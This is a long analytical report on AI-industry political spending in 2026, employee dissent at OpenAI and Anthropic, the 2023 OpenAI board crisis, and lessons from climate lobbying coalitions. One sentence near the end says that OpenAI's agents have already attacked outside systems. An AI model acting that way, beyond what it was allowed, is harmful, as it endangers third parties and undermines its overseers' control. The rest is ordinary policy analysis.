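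It also does not separate worries about AI safety from anger about data centres. Public First's leader, Brad Carson, called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts." The polls support him if he means that the industry is unpopular, but they give much weaker support to any particular rule for frontier models.

### What would show that the money changed votes

Citation Needed, which publishes the tracker that Stan used, counts the AI industry as having achieved its goal in a race if the candidate the industry supported won or the one it opposed lost. This describes the outcome fairly, but it gives a network full credit for backing someone who would have won anyway.

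To measure the effect of its advertisements, a network would have to withhold them from some voters at random. Think Big, for example, could have sent its mailings about Palantir to a random half of the Democratic households in Manhattan and then surveyed both halves. A shift of two percentage points could have reversed the result there. To have a good chance of detecting a shift that small, the survey would need nearly 10,000 people in each group, whereas an ordinary national poll questions about 1,000 in total. Television advertisements are even harder to test, because a broadcaster can't easily show an advertisement to one apartment and hide it from the next.

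Without an experiment, researchers could compare similar districts where the networks did and didn't spend, but the results could mislead because the networks choose their races carefully. If they prefer likely winners, a simple comparison will overstate the effect of their money. If they spend to rescue struggling candidates, as Building the Future did with Graham, the money will look useless or even harmful.

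The main purpose of this spending may be to gain politicians' goodwill rather than to change votes. AI companies and executives gave $108,887 directly to the campaign of Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and $104,300 to that of Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, according to Citation Needed. Both men hold seats that their parties almost never lose, so the donors more likely wanted to be on good terms with whichever party won.

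The same motive could explain much of Leading the Future's spending on safe seats. If it does, the better test is how members of Congress behave after the election. A researcher could record each member's position on AI laws before any money arrived, then compare the later behavior of members who received it with that of similar members who didn't. Recording the earlier position is essential because the network's existing allies would probably vote its way even without the money.

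Early signs of what the spending bought are mixed. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the election for governor of Florida, but he backed state AI rules that its donors oppose. McAdams, one of its main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat for whom it spent nearly $600,000, stressed "preserving American innovation and competitiveness", which is closer to the group's view. The Lever, an investigative news outlet, found that AI-linked donors had given unusually large support to the five members of the House Democrats' AI commission, according to Common Dreams. Any federal AI law will test what that support bought, though Foushee, one of the five, received more of it from Public First than from investors.

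Leading the Future also has an easier task than its opponents, who have to get a law through both houses and past the president. Leading the Future only has to stop it at one of these stages. It could therefore lose most of its contested races, fail to change public opinion, and still block a law with the help of a few senators who are grateful for its support or afraid it will spend against them.

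## Dissent inside AI companies and venture firms

Employees of an AI company have no say in which politicians their executives support, but they can quit, complain, leak messages or give money to the other side. In November 2023 almost all of OpenAI's staff sided with Sam Altman and the investors against a board that was supposed to put humanity ahead of profit, but in 2026 some of them attacked the alliance between their president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists behind Leading the Future.

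### The board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying little more than that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Brockman quit the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, traced Sam Altman's dismissal to Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member. In an email published in Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026), Scott told colleagues that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss". Sutskever had compiled memos about Altman's conduct, as had Dario Amodei before he left to found Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that the memos alleged a pattern of deception and manipulation.

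Microsoft and other investors wanted Altman back but couldn't vote the directors out, because a nonprofit controlled OpenAI. Text messages from Musk's lawsuit, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Directionally very bad*, show how Altman's supporters got around this. On Sunday evening Murati told Altman that the directors wanted a new chief executive that night and "don't care if everyone quits". The directors chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Just before midnight, Altman told Murati that the staff needed "a petition of everyone saying they will quit".

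Satya Nadella of Microsoft had meanwhile offered to put Altman and Brockman in charge of a new AI subsidiary. At 1:16 on Monday morning, Murati asked him to confirm a sentence that promised every OpenAI employee a job there "with the same compensation". She said the organisers were removing it from the public document and would tell the staff privately. Nadella confirmed the promise a few hours later. The published letter mentioned the jobs but not the pay.

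Nearly 500 people had signed the letter when Murati described it to Scott that day, and more than 700 of about 770 employees eventually did. They said they might leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. By Tuesday night the two sides had agreed that Altman would return. Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss him, kept his seat on a new board with Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

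The investors had little formal power over the board, and the staff had little reason to quit without other jobs to go to. Microsoft's job offer let the staff threaten to resign en masse, which also gave the investors a way to put pressure on the directors.

### Why the staff signed

Money is the most obvious explanation. OpenAI had been arranging a sale of employees' shares to investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, at a valuation of about $86 billion. The sale would almost certainly fail if most of the staff left. For example, if an employee hoped to sell $2 million of shares and thought Altman's return would raise the chance of the sale from 30 to 90 percent, his return was worth an expected $1.2 million to her, even if she agreed with the board about his honesty.

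Employees also had reasons unrelated to the sale. The board had explained so little that they could hardly judge whether it was right. Some suspected a plot to help a rival. Altman texted Murati that the team thought the directors wanted OpenAI's intellectual property to go to Anthropic, and she replied that the directors only wanted to keep his hand off AGI. Others may have wanted to keep working with the same colleagues. On Monday morning Murati asked Nadella to show support publicly, because competitors were trying to recruit the technical staff and she didn't want to lose researchers to Demis Hassabis or Elon Musk.

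Social pressure probably mattered too. Once most of the company had signed, anyone who refused risked working for a chief executive whose return they had not supported. Even Sutskever signed, three days after helping to dismiss Altman, so a signature is weak evidence of what the signer thought of Altman. Fortune (2024) reported that Murati still faced resentment over her part in the dismissal when she left in September 2024, though her spokesperson disputed its account.

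Comparing the signers' shareholdings would not tell us much, because nearly everyone signed. Even if all of the roughly 70 who didn't sign were in the half of the staff with fewer shares, 82 percent of that half would still have signed. The letter shows that hardly anyone had a strong enough reason not to sign, but not how many signed for the money.

### The right to warn

In *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, Goldman (2024) called the OpenAI of November 2023 "a model of unity". Six months later, Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had together led the company's work on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024).

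The public also learned that month why former employees had said so little. OpenAI had asked people who left to sign a promise never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After an outcry, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's earned shares and released former employees from the promise.

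On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticizing the company over risks, to let employees report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, and much of what worried the signatories was legal. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

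All four current OpenAI employees who signed the June 2024 letter withheld their names, while the OpenAI signatories who gave theirs had already left. Signing was riskier than refusing, the reverse of the situation in November 2023, so we can't conclude that only thirteen people agreed with the letter. It asked for freedom to speak rather than for any particular law, so someone who opposed SB 1047 could have signed it without contradiction.

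### The campaign against Leading the Future

Greg and Anna Brockman each gave $12.5 million to Leading the Future in 2025, and the network said they would give the same again in 2026. They also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC, which was almost a quarter of what it raised in the second half of 2025, according to figures in The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman donates $25 million to Trump's MAGA Inc*.

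By February 2026, some OpenAI employees were uneasy about cofounder Greg Brockman's political donations. They accepted that the company had to deal with politicians but thought the sums were larger than its business required, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*, a summary of Brockman's interview with WIRED. Brockman said that people at OpenAI had never all agreed. In 2025, he had written that being pro-AI "does not mean being anti-regulation", according to a later Reuters report.

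In May, employees questioned Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, about the company's links to the network. One of them described the tense meeting to Transformer for its article *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Employees had also been disappointed that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. OpenAI dropped its support and endorsed the stricter SB 315.

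On 1 June OpenAI said in a statement that no outside political group spoke for it. Lovely reported that Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, previewed the statement for employees that day. OpenAI also wrote that it had never given money to a super PAC, and that groups campaigning on AI should avoid astroturfing, which means disguising a paid campaign as a grassroots one. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said he was happy with the statement and disliked much of what he had heard about Leading the Future.

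Days later, Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, admitted that one of its contractors was behind several anonymous accounts on X. One account, "John Doomer", pretended to oppose AI and posted a picture of an assault rifle, according to the newsletter Obsolete.

Around 11 June, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" about how the network reflected on OpenAI, and that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". The public learned of this more than three months later, on 30 September, when *The New York Times* obtained the message, according to Stan (2026) in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*.

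Employees were also giving money to the other side. Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, reported in July that seven of them had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, including $200,000 from one research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe. He gave another $200,000 to Dream NYC, which supported Alex Bores, and $28,000 to the campaigns of Bores, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel. He told WIRED that four years of his safety research could be wasted unless it led to rules that held companies accountable.

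By the end of March 2026, Anthropic's employees had made 302 donations worth more than $880,000, and OpenAI's employees had made 162 worth more than $300,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. The Anthropic donors agreed with their chief executive. Many of the largest OpenAI donors appeared to work on safety. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, found that the top donors among OpenAI's staff backed the same side as Anthropic's.

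Donation totals can hide disagreement among a company's employees. A tracker run by Transformer lists $12.6 million in gifts from OpenAI employees, but $12.5 million of that is Greg Brockman's contribution to Leading the Future, which campaigns for lighter rules. Most of the employees who donated gave to its opponents.

### OpenAI's account and Transformer's reporting

OpenAI and Transformer gave different accounts of how close the company was to the network. Much of the dispute concerns Lehane and Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI.

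| Question | OpenAI's account | Transformer's reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid? | The Brockmans gave their own money, and the company gave nothing | Leamer wrote in May that four entities funded his project and that OpenAI was one of them |
| Who set it up? | The founders of the network consulted Lehane in 2025 | Lehane advised on creating the whole network, and people in AI policy think he chose Josh Vlasto to help lead it |
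| Who controls it? | OpenAI doesn't direct the network or see how it operates | Leamer wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say", though they deal with the network's two leaders rather than with him |

These claims are mostly compatible. Build American AI gets money from Leading the Future, and about a third of the main committee's money came from the Brockmans, so Leamer may have written "OpenAI" when he meant its president. His messages are poor evidence that OpenAI itself paid anything, though they are good evidence of how someone inside the network saw its backers. The network's spokesman denied that it had ever received money from OpenAI and said that Vlasto and his co-leader, Zac Moffatt, made all the decisions.

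OpenAI's statement is more misleading in what it left out. It described the Brockmans' involvement as personal but did not mention that Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, had helped set up the network. According to Obsolete, Lehane has admitted this to WIRED but says he is no longer involved. Michael Page, a former OpenAI lawyer, suggested that Lehane could still shut the network down. Page asked people on social media to correct him if he was wrong, and apparently nobody did, but that doesn't prove much.

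Congressional aides may not have cared about the distinction. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that they routinely said "OpenAI wants" before describing what Leading the Future wanted. This is probably why Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher at OpenAI, was pleased that staff could now show the June statement to people in Congress.

### Did the staff change Brockman's mind?

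The network had told *The New York Times* that the second gift would arrive in the first quarter of 2026, and it hadn't come by the end of March, so the May meeting can't have caused the original delay. The reports of staff donations to Guardrails Alliance appeared a month after Brockman's message, so they can't have caused his decision, though they may have discouraged him from reversing it.

Greg Casar, the Texas congressman who wants to pause AI development, credited progressives who had worked to make the network "toxic", according to Truthout's *Reject AI Billionaire Cash, Progressive Caucus Leader Casar Tells Democrats*. Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from both inside and outside OpenAI. Customers had also organised a boycott called QuitGPT, mostly over Brockman's support for Trump. Brockman's message cited the distraction for "people here", which favours the staff's version,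 but he was writing to those people and needed to calm them.

The staff probably contributed to Brockman's decision not to make a second gift to Leading the Future, but he gave up little. He saved $25 million, and the group kept his first gift and had plenty of money without the second. Brockman also kept his authority at OpenAI. In August he told its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, that her time there was ending, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety*.

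The staff may have had a larger effect on policy. After OpenAI endorsed SB 315, Build American AI endorsed it too, and Leading the Future endorsed New York's RAISE Act after spending millions against its sponsor. Another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz had opposed both bills. Transformer suggests that the network was trying to please two donors who no longer agreed. However, Build American AI waited until SB 315 had passed, when endorsing it required no sacrifice. Both laws mainly require disclosure, and Leading the Future kept funding candidates who opposed strict rules.

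### Jacob Coxon and John O'Farrell

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote that both of his former employers were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw his posts. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he thought many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped the stakes. He wrote that Anthropic's staff had grasped them but felt they must win the race before someone less careful did.

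Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic before he owned any of its shares, as Mills (2026) first reported in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. Employees receive their first shares after six months, and he had been there for four, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he stood to lose money if his warning frightened investors. That makes it hard to explain his resignation as self-interest.

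Coxon's sacrifice is evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show that he was right. He spent most of his three years in the field at OpenAI, so he had seen relatively little of Anthropic, and he told Axios he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors. He was warning about what the pressure to race would eventually make companies do.

Evan Hubinger, a more senior colleague who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger nevertheless stayed at the company. Two researchers can therefore be equally worried about the danger but disagree about whether they can reduce it from inside a frontier company, so counting only resignations would miss people like Hubinger.

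John O'Farrell, the first general partner that Andreessen and Horowitz hired, opposed their political spending in a June 2026 essay, *We Can't Let My Former V.C. Colleagues Buy Off Our Democracy* (O'Farrell, 2026). He accused Leading the Future of trying to intimidate politicians who engage "too aggressively" with AI policy. He thought the effort would fail because voters already believe that the wealthy have rigged the system.

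O'Farrell also opposed Public First's spending, and he shared his former colleagues' fear that bad regulation could hold back a valuable technology. He wanted the industry to spend its money on educating politicians, studying job losses and using AI to look for a cancer cure. He objected mainly to the firm's methods, so his dissent is better evidence that investors disagree about political tactics than that they are starting to support binding rules for frontier models.

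O'Farrell's essay had no visible effect on the firm, which had already given its $50 million. Partners have less leverage over a venture firm than researchers have over an AI company. A departing partner normally can't take the firm's stakes in its companies along, and a critic may lose future deals with former colleagues. O'Farrell could speak more freely because he no longer worked at the firm.

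### What gives staff leverage, and what weakens it

A frontier company depends on a fairly small number of people whom its rivals would hire immediately. OpenAI was worth roughly $600 billion at the end of 2025, judging by its foundation's stake. If a few departures lowered that value by 0.004 percent, shareholders would lose about the amount of Brockman's second gift. Employees warned on Slack that the political alliance could drive colleagues to Anthropic, according to the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm's summary of Lovely's article.

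This leverage helps whichever side is offering the jobs. In 2023 Microsoft, an investor that wanted Altman back, made the offer. In 2026 the most attractive alternative was Anthropic, which favoured stricter rules, so a threat to leave put pressure on OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future. Coxon thought both companies were reckless, so he couldn't use a rival in this way and relied mainly on publicity.

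Employees can use arguments about reputation to persuade even executives who don't share their fears. A manager who thinks catastrophic risk is exaggerated may still care that customers are cancelling subscriptions or that congressional aides mistake a super PAC for the company. In his Slack message, Brockman regretted the effect on OpenAI but did not say the network was wrong about regulation.

Equity makes quitting expensive. Most researchers who left large AI companies over safety had stayed for years and sold shares first, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat*. Upcoming stock-market listings strengthen this effect, since many of Anthropic's employees can't sell most of their shares until spring 2027. If more of them resign after that date, it may be because they can afford to, rather than because they have become more worried.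 But a public scandal could also do more harm to a company that is about to sell shares. Shares also help employees fund dissent, since few employees in other industries could give $428,000 to political campaigns.

Confidentiality terms can stop employees from publishing the evidence behind a warning, even without a ban on criticism. Outsiders then have to judge the person giving the warning. This may be why reports on Coxon focused so much on the shares he gave up, although giving them up is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

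### How many employees the dissenters represent

Leaks and resignations make dissent look more common than it is, because contented employees rarely contact a journalist or announce that they are staying. OpenAI had about 10,000 employees in the summer of 2026, judging by the share who signed "Pacing the Frontier". The seven employees who gave to Guardrails Alliance were fewer than one in a thousand. If 3 percent of the staff objected strongly to Brockman's gift, those 300 people could fill a Slack channel with complaints, and someone reading the leaked messages could not tell whether 3 percent or 30 percent had objected.

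The named critics also had similar jobs. Wolfe and Julie Steele, another donor to Guardrails Alliance, are alignment researchers, and Cerón Uribe has worked on reducing AI's harm to society. It is therefore safer to say that safety researchers at OpenAI turned against the alliance with investors than that OpenAI's staff did. Others may oppose it but be afraid to say so publicly, as the anonymous signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" suggest.

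Nearly everyone at OpenAI signed the 2023 letter, but it doesn't show what the staff of 2026 think. The company had about 770 employees in 2023, so more than nine in ten of its 2026 staff had joined since, and several of the best-known safety researchers had left. Signing also protected people's jobs and share sales, whereas objecting to Brockman's gift put neither at much risk. The same mixture of loyalty, fear and self-interest could therefore have led staff to support the investors in 2023 and oppose them in 2026.

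## Research on lobbying coalitions in other industries

Greg Brockman stopped giving money to Leading the Future without saying that it was wrong about regulation. In the late 1990s, several oil and car companies similarly left a lobbying group that fought limits on greenhouse gases, though some of them continued to oppose the limits. Political scientists have studied such alliances for decades, and their work offers some guidance on which members of an AI coalition are likely to leave, and when.

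### Shared beliefs and alliances of convenience

In the 1980s the political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed the advocacy coalition framework to explain policy disputes that last a decade or more. In *Theories of the Policy Process*, Sabatier (2007) sorts people's political beliefs into three levels. Deep core beliefs are general convictions, such as whether to trust governments or markets, which people mostly acquire in childhood and rarely change. Policy core beliefs apply these convictions to a whole field, including how serious a problem is, what causes it and who should deal with it. Secondary beliefs concern details. In AI policy, the view that a government should be able to block a dangerous model is a policy core belief, while a preference for reporting incidents within 72 hours rather than 15 days is a secondary one.

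An advocacy coalition consists of people and organisations that share policy core beliefs and coordinate at least a little. Sabatier expects its members to compromise on secondary beliefs first, and the line-up of allies and opponents to stay fairly stable for about ten years. Fear helps hold each side together because of what Sabatier calls the "devil shift", in which people in a long dispute come to think their opponents are more powerful and more malicious than they are.

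Major change usually needs a shock from outside the field, such as a recession or a change of government. It can also follow a disaster within the field, such as an oil spill, which makes the dominant coalition doubt its policies. Opponents may also negotiate a settlement, but normally only when both sides find the existing situation intolerable.

Members of an alliance of convenience want the same result but share few beliefs about the field. Examples include Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists and the groups that defeated the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. From outside, such an alliance can look like an advocacy coalition, whose members share policy core beliefs, until someone offers one member a separate deal. A member who only wanted what the deal offers should accept it and leave, while one who shares the group's core beliefs should refuse.

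### Studies of why groups cooperate and whether it works

Christopher Weible, who wrote the 2007 chapter with Sabatier, tested the framework in a dispute over California's plan to protect marine life along parts of its coast. He asked participants which organisations they tried to coordinate with. Shared policy core beliefs predicted their answers better than their perceptions of who had power. Commercial and recreational fishers both opposed the protected areas, but they blamed different causes for the problem and formed separate groups. The study can't establish that beliefs came first, since people who work together for years may also come to think alike.

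Two other studies that Sabatier describes give self-interest a larger role. Jenkins-Smith and Gilbert St. Clair studied disputes over offshore oil leases and found that self-interest mattered more to organisations with economic aims than to ideological ones. Daniel Nohrstedt examined Swedish nuclear policy after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and found that political actors gave up some of their policy core beliefs for party unity and votes, though a single episode can't show how often this happens.

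Sabatier also expects leaders of ideological groups to be less free to change position than leaders of business groups. This fits the reaction to Anthropic's leaked bill. The company could offer to limit state laws in return for a federal standard, but safety groups whose supporters joined to get strict rules were much less free to bargain.

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, examines what makes lobbying succeed. They asked a random sample of Washington lobbyists what they had most recently worked on, then followed the resulting 98 issues and compared each side's resources with the outcome. On most issues policy had not changed after two years, and the richer side had only a small advantage. Money may still matter, because wealthy organisations often lobbied on both sides and may have cancelled each other out.

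Geoffrey Lorenz's *Prioritized Interests* (2020) studied thousands of bills in Congress and the organisations that supported them. Committees were more likely to consider a bill if its supporters came from many different industries and causes. The number of supporters and their campaign contributions made little difference. Robin Phinney similarly argued in *Strange Bedfellows* (2017), a book about lobbying on American welfare reform, that legislators treat an unusual alliance as a sign of broad support.

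Neither study was an experiment, so the diversity of a bill's supporters may be a result of its already good chance of passing rather than a cause. Phinney's interviews help with this because they can show whether people in Congress noticed an alliance, but lobbyists may exaggerate how much their own strategy mattered.

### The Global Climate Coalition

In June 1989, a year after the climate scientist James Hansen's testimony to Congress alarmed industry, sixteen organisations formed the Global Climate Coalition within the National Association of Manufacturers, an American business group. Brulle (2022) reports in *Advocating inaction* that the coalition had 79 members by June 1991. Oil and gas organisations made up only about 15 percent of the membership on average, while electric utilities and the coal, steel and rail industries together made up about 45 percent.

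The coalition argued that climate science was uncertain, that limits on emissions would cost too much, and that developing countries would have to accept limits too. Members could want the same result without all believing the first argument. In an internal memo in December 1995, the coalition's own scientists told it that nearly all the arguments against human-caused climate change were false. It kept calling the science uncertain, and in 1996 it took part in a campaign against Ben Santer, a lead author of the United Nations climate panel's latest report. Brulle dates the first divisions in the coalition to this period.

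Its greatest success came in July 1997, when the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The Clinton administration still agreed to the Kyoto Protocol that December but never asked the Senate to ratify it.

By then the coalition had begun to lose members. The table draws on Brulle, on a *New York Times* report (Bradsher, 1999, *Ford Announces Its Withdrawal From Global Climate Coalition*), on Grist's *How the Global Climate Coalition derailed climate action* and on the article *Fossil fuel coalition is burning out*.

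| Company | When it left | Evidence about why |
|---|---|---|
| BP | October 1996 according to Brulle, 1997 according to others | The coalition's position on climate science was losing credibility, and European environmental groups had criticised BP |
| Shell | 1997 or 1998 | European groups had criticised it too, and activists protested at its shareholder meeting in May 1997 |
| Ford | December 1999 | It said that membership had become an obstacle to its environmental goals |
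| DaimlerChrysler, Texaco, Southern Company and General Motors | By mid-March 2000 | Companies hinted that membership conflicted with their public image |

Ford's departure is the best documented. In 1997 its chairman, Alexander Trotman, stood outside the White House and denounced the government's plans for a climate treaty. William Clay Ford Jr., a long-standing environmentalist, replaced him in early 1999. According to The Independent, the company accepted that global warming was a threat and planned to launch hydrogen-powered cars in California. Ford had also invested $420 million in a fuel-cell partnership in 1997 (The Auto Channel, 2000), so it had a product to sell to people who worried about emissions.

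Ford still opposed the Kyoto Protocol when it left the Global Climate Coalition. In its resignation letter, which the Competitive Enterprise Institute quoted, Ford promised to keep working on "technology-based voluntary approaches". The coalition responded that its position and Ford's "remain identical", and blamed the departure on misinformation from activists, particularly the group Ozone Action (Global Climate Coalition, 1999).

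That was true of the treaty but not of the science. The coalition's chairman, Connie Holmes, told Bradsher that it wanted more research into whether global warming was a problem at all. Sabatier's framework places both the seriousness of a problem and the government's role in solving it in the policy core. Ford and the coalition agreed about the government's role but not about the seriousness of the problem, and no one could have predicted from the framework alone which would matter more.

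Saving money can't explain these departures. The coalition's income peaked at about $1.7 million in 1997, when it had between 45 and 70 members, so the average member paid roughly $24,000 to $38,000. Ford could easily afford that. Being listed as a member probably hurt a company trying to look green much more than the dues did.

Another explanation is that members no longer needed the coalition. A coalition official said that after Kyoto many American companies expected the treaty to fail in the Senate and "turned their attention elsewhere". This could explain why so many left within a few months, but not why BP left before governments had agreed on the treaty. For the later departures, reputation and declining need are hard to separate because Ford's change of chairman, Ozone Action's campaign, the shareholder resolutions and the treaty's poor prospects all date from about the same time.

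Exxon is a useful comparison because it was in the same business as BP and Shell but kept fighting mandatory limits on emissions. Its science strategy manager, Brian Flannery, told van den Hove, Le Menestrel and de Bettignies (2001), in *Should Business Influence the Science and Politics of Global Environmental Change?*, that Exxon relied on scientific and economic analysis while its two rivals had motives "mainly of a political nature". Flannery was not neutral, but European voters did worry more about the climate than Americans did. Skjærseth and Skodvin, in *Climate change and the oil industry*, also look for explanations of the companies' positions in their home countries as well as in the companies themselves. By 1999 Flannery was calling climate change a legitimate concern, yet Exxon still rejected mandatory limits.

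In March 2000 the coalition restricted its membership to trade associations. Companies could then be represented without being named as members, as the American Petroleum Institute had represented the major oil companies from the start. The coalition stopped work in the summer of 2001, after President George W. Bush had rejected the Kyoto Protocol. White House talking points for a meeting with the coalition that June credited its members with influencing his decision.

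The head of Ozone Action was badly wrong about American politics when he said, after Ford left, that "the debate over global warming is coming to a close". The departures embarrassed the coalition but didn't prevent it from getting what it wanted. The coalition wasn't solely responsible for that outcome, since labour unions, farm groups, think tanks and other business groups had also fought mandatory limits.

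### The US Climate Action Partnership

In January 2007, ten companies took the opposite approach and joined four environmental groups to found the US Climate Action Partnership. The partnership asked Congress to cap greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. Its founders included BP's American arm, General Electric, Duke Energy and the Natural Resources Defense Council. The companies expected Congress to act eventually and wanted to influence the details.

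In June 2009 the House of Representatives passed the Waxman–Markey bill, which resembled the partnership's plan, 219 to 212. The Senate never voted on it. In February 2010 BP, the oil company ConocoPhillips and the machinery maker Caterpillar left the partnership.

The two oil companies objected to how Congress proposed to divide the costs. Under the House bill, the electricity sector would have received about 35 percent of the permits and oil refiners about 2 percent, even though refiners would have needed permits for the fuel their customers burned. A company could therefore have sincerely supported a cap in 2007 and still opposed this one in 2010.

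The partnership's failure also suggests a limit to Lorenz's finding. Diverse support may help a bill get through committee, but this one passed the House and then fell short of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. The political scientist Theda Skocpol later argued that the bill's supporters had focused on bargaining with companies in Washington and built too little popular support across the country. Companies and AI safety groups that negotiate a federal law together could make the same mistake.

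### When members leave

Ford's case suggests that a member may leave when the coalition hurts its reputation, even if it still agrees with the coalition's main demand. Brockman's decision to cancel his second gift fits this well. Companies that sell to the public are therefore likely to leave before venture firms, which have no subscribers to lose. The climate evidence is mixed, however, because Southern Company also left, even though most of its customers couldn't choose another electricity supplier.

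**Unequal costs.** BP and ConocoPhillips left the partnership when a general principle became a bill that treated them worse than other members. Anthropic's move towards supporting SB 1047 is partly similar, since its existing safety policy made the bill easier to accept. But OpenAI, which had also published a safety framework, opposed the bill. AI companies with similar costs can therefore take different political positions, as BP and Exxon did.

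This condition may matter more in future. Several AI companies now support independent testing in general, but they have not yet had to agree on who pays for it, which models it covers or whether it applies to open-weight models. The climate partnership lasted about three years before a similar dispute split it.

The Democrats' victory in November 2026 changed what was politically possible, and is the sort of outside shock Sabatier describes. After it, Lori Trahan began revising her bill to set a minimum for state AI laws instead of a maximum.

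Success can also break up a coalition. Members of the Global Climate Coalition lost interest once they thought the treaty was dead. If Congress overrode state AI laws, investors and AI companies that agree on little except preemption would have less reason to work together. Departures from a coalition are therefore not always a sign that it is failing.

**Pressure from staff.** Staff pressure may have led OpenAI to stop supporting an Illinois liability bill that some employees disliked, but the company may also have had other reasons. The evidence for this condition comes almost entirely from AI. In the climate cases, the known pressure on companies came from campaigners, shareholders and, at Ford, a new chairman. Those cases are also a weak guide because AI researchers probably have more leverage than most employees of car or oil companies did.

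### Where the comparison fails

The climate coalition spread its costs over dozens of members, so losing BP hurt its reputation much more than its budget. Leading the Future depends on very few donors, so losing one can remove a large part of its future income, but it also has far fewer donors who might leave.

In 1995 the United Nations climate panel concluded that the evidence suggested a "discernible human influence" on the climate, which made it increasingly embarrassing for companies to belong to groups that denied it. AI researchers disagree much more about the risk of catastrophe, so an AI company can reject the most alarming estimates without contradicting a scientific consensus. A company would find it harder to deny that AI agents can attack outside systems, because OpenAI's agents have already done so.

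Many of the people who warn about AI also build it, and some own shares in the companies they criticise. This makes the division between critics and industry much less clear than in the climate dispute, where climate scientists generally did not design oil rigs or receive part of their pay in oil company shares.

Sabatier's framework may also suit AI badly because it was built around established fields where people have argued for years. In *New issues on the agenda*, Ingold, Wiget and colleagues study four new issues, including fracking and pesticide risks, and ask whether people's beliefs follow the same hierarchy when an issue is new. People in a new field may not have settled on their policy core beliefs yet. Dario Amodei's growing support for binding rules between 2024 and 2026 could mean that he changed coalitions, but it could equally mean that he was still making up his mind as the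 technology improved.

### AI politics in other countries

American disputes over AI often divide parties internally, as the moratorium divided the Republicans. What politicians say in parliament can help show whether AI divides them in the same way in other countries.

For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches that politicians in 33 national parliaments, including the US Congress, made between January 2023 and April 2026. They used a language model to identify the 5,317 about AI and work, and to record whether each described AI as a threat or an opportunity and what response it favoured. On a sample of 538 speeches, the model's labels matched a human coder's about 98 percent of the time on whether a speech was relevant. They were somewhat less accurate on the harder question of what the speaker thought.

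Politicians mostly wanted to encourage AI. Investment and support for adoption made up 55 percent of the responses they mentioned, regulation 22 percent, training 21 percent and compensation for workers 2 percent. Conservative, liberal and Christian democratic parties usually described AI as an opportunity. About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view described it as a threat, and the radical left was the only group that mainly favoured regulation. Social democrats described AI as a threat about as often as an opportunity, but leaned towards encouraging it.

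The main contrast with the American fight over state laws is in how the populist right behaved. In the parliaments that Chueri and Törnberg studied, radical-right parties generally sided with the mainstream right and promoted AI, even though workers at risk from automation are more likely to vote for them. In the United States, Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis opposed the technology industry over the moratorium. But they were defending children, consumers and the powers of the states as well as workers, so the contrast may be due more to the issues under debate than to the countries.

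Governing parties were also friendlier to AI than opposition parties, even after Chueri and Törnberg allowed for ideology, country and year. That fits the French government's defence of Mistral during the negotiations over the EU AI Act. A party in power has to worry about growth and whether the country has AI companies of its own. The study can't show that taking office changes politicians' views, because it compares different parties rather than following the same party into government.

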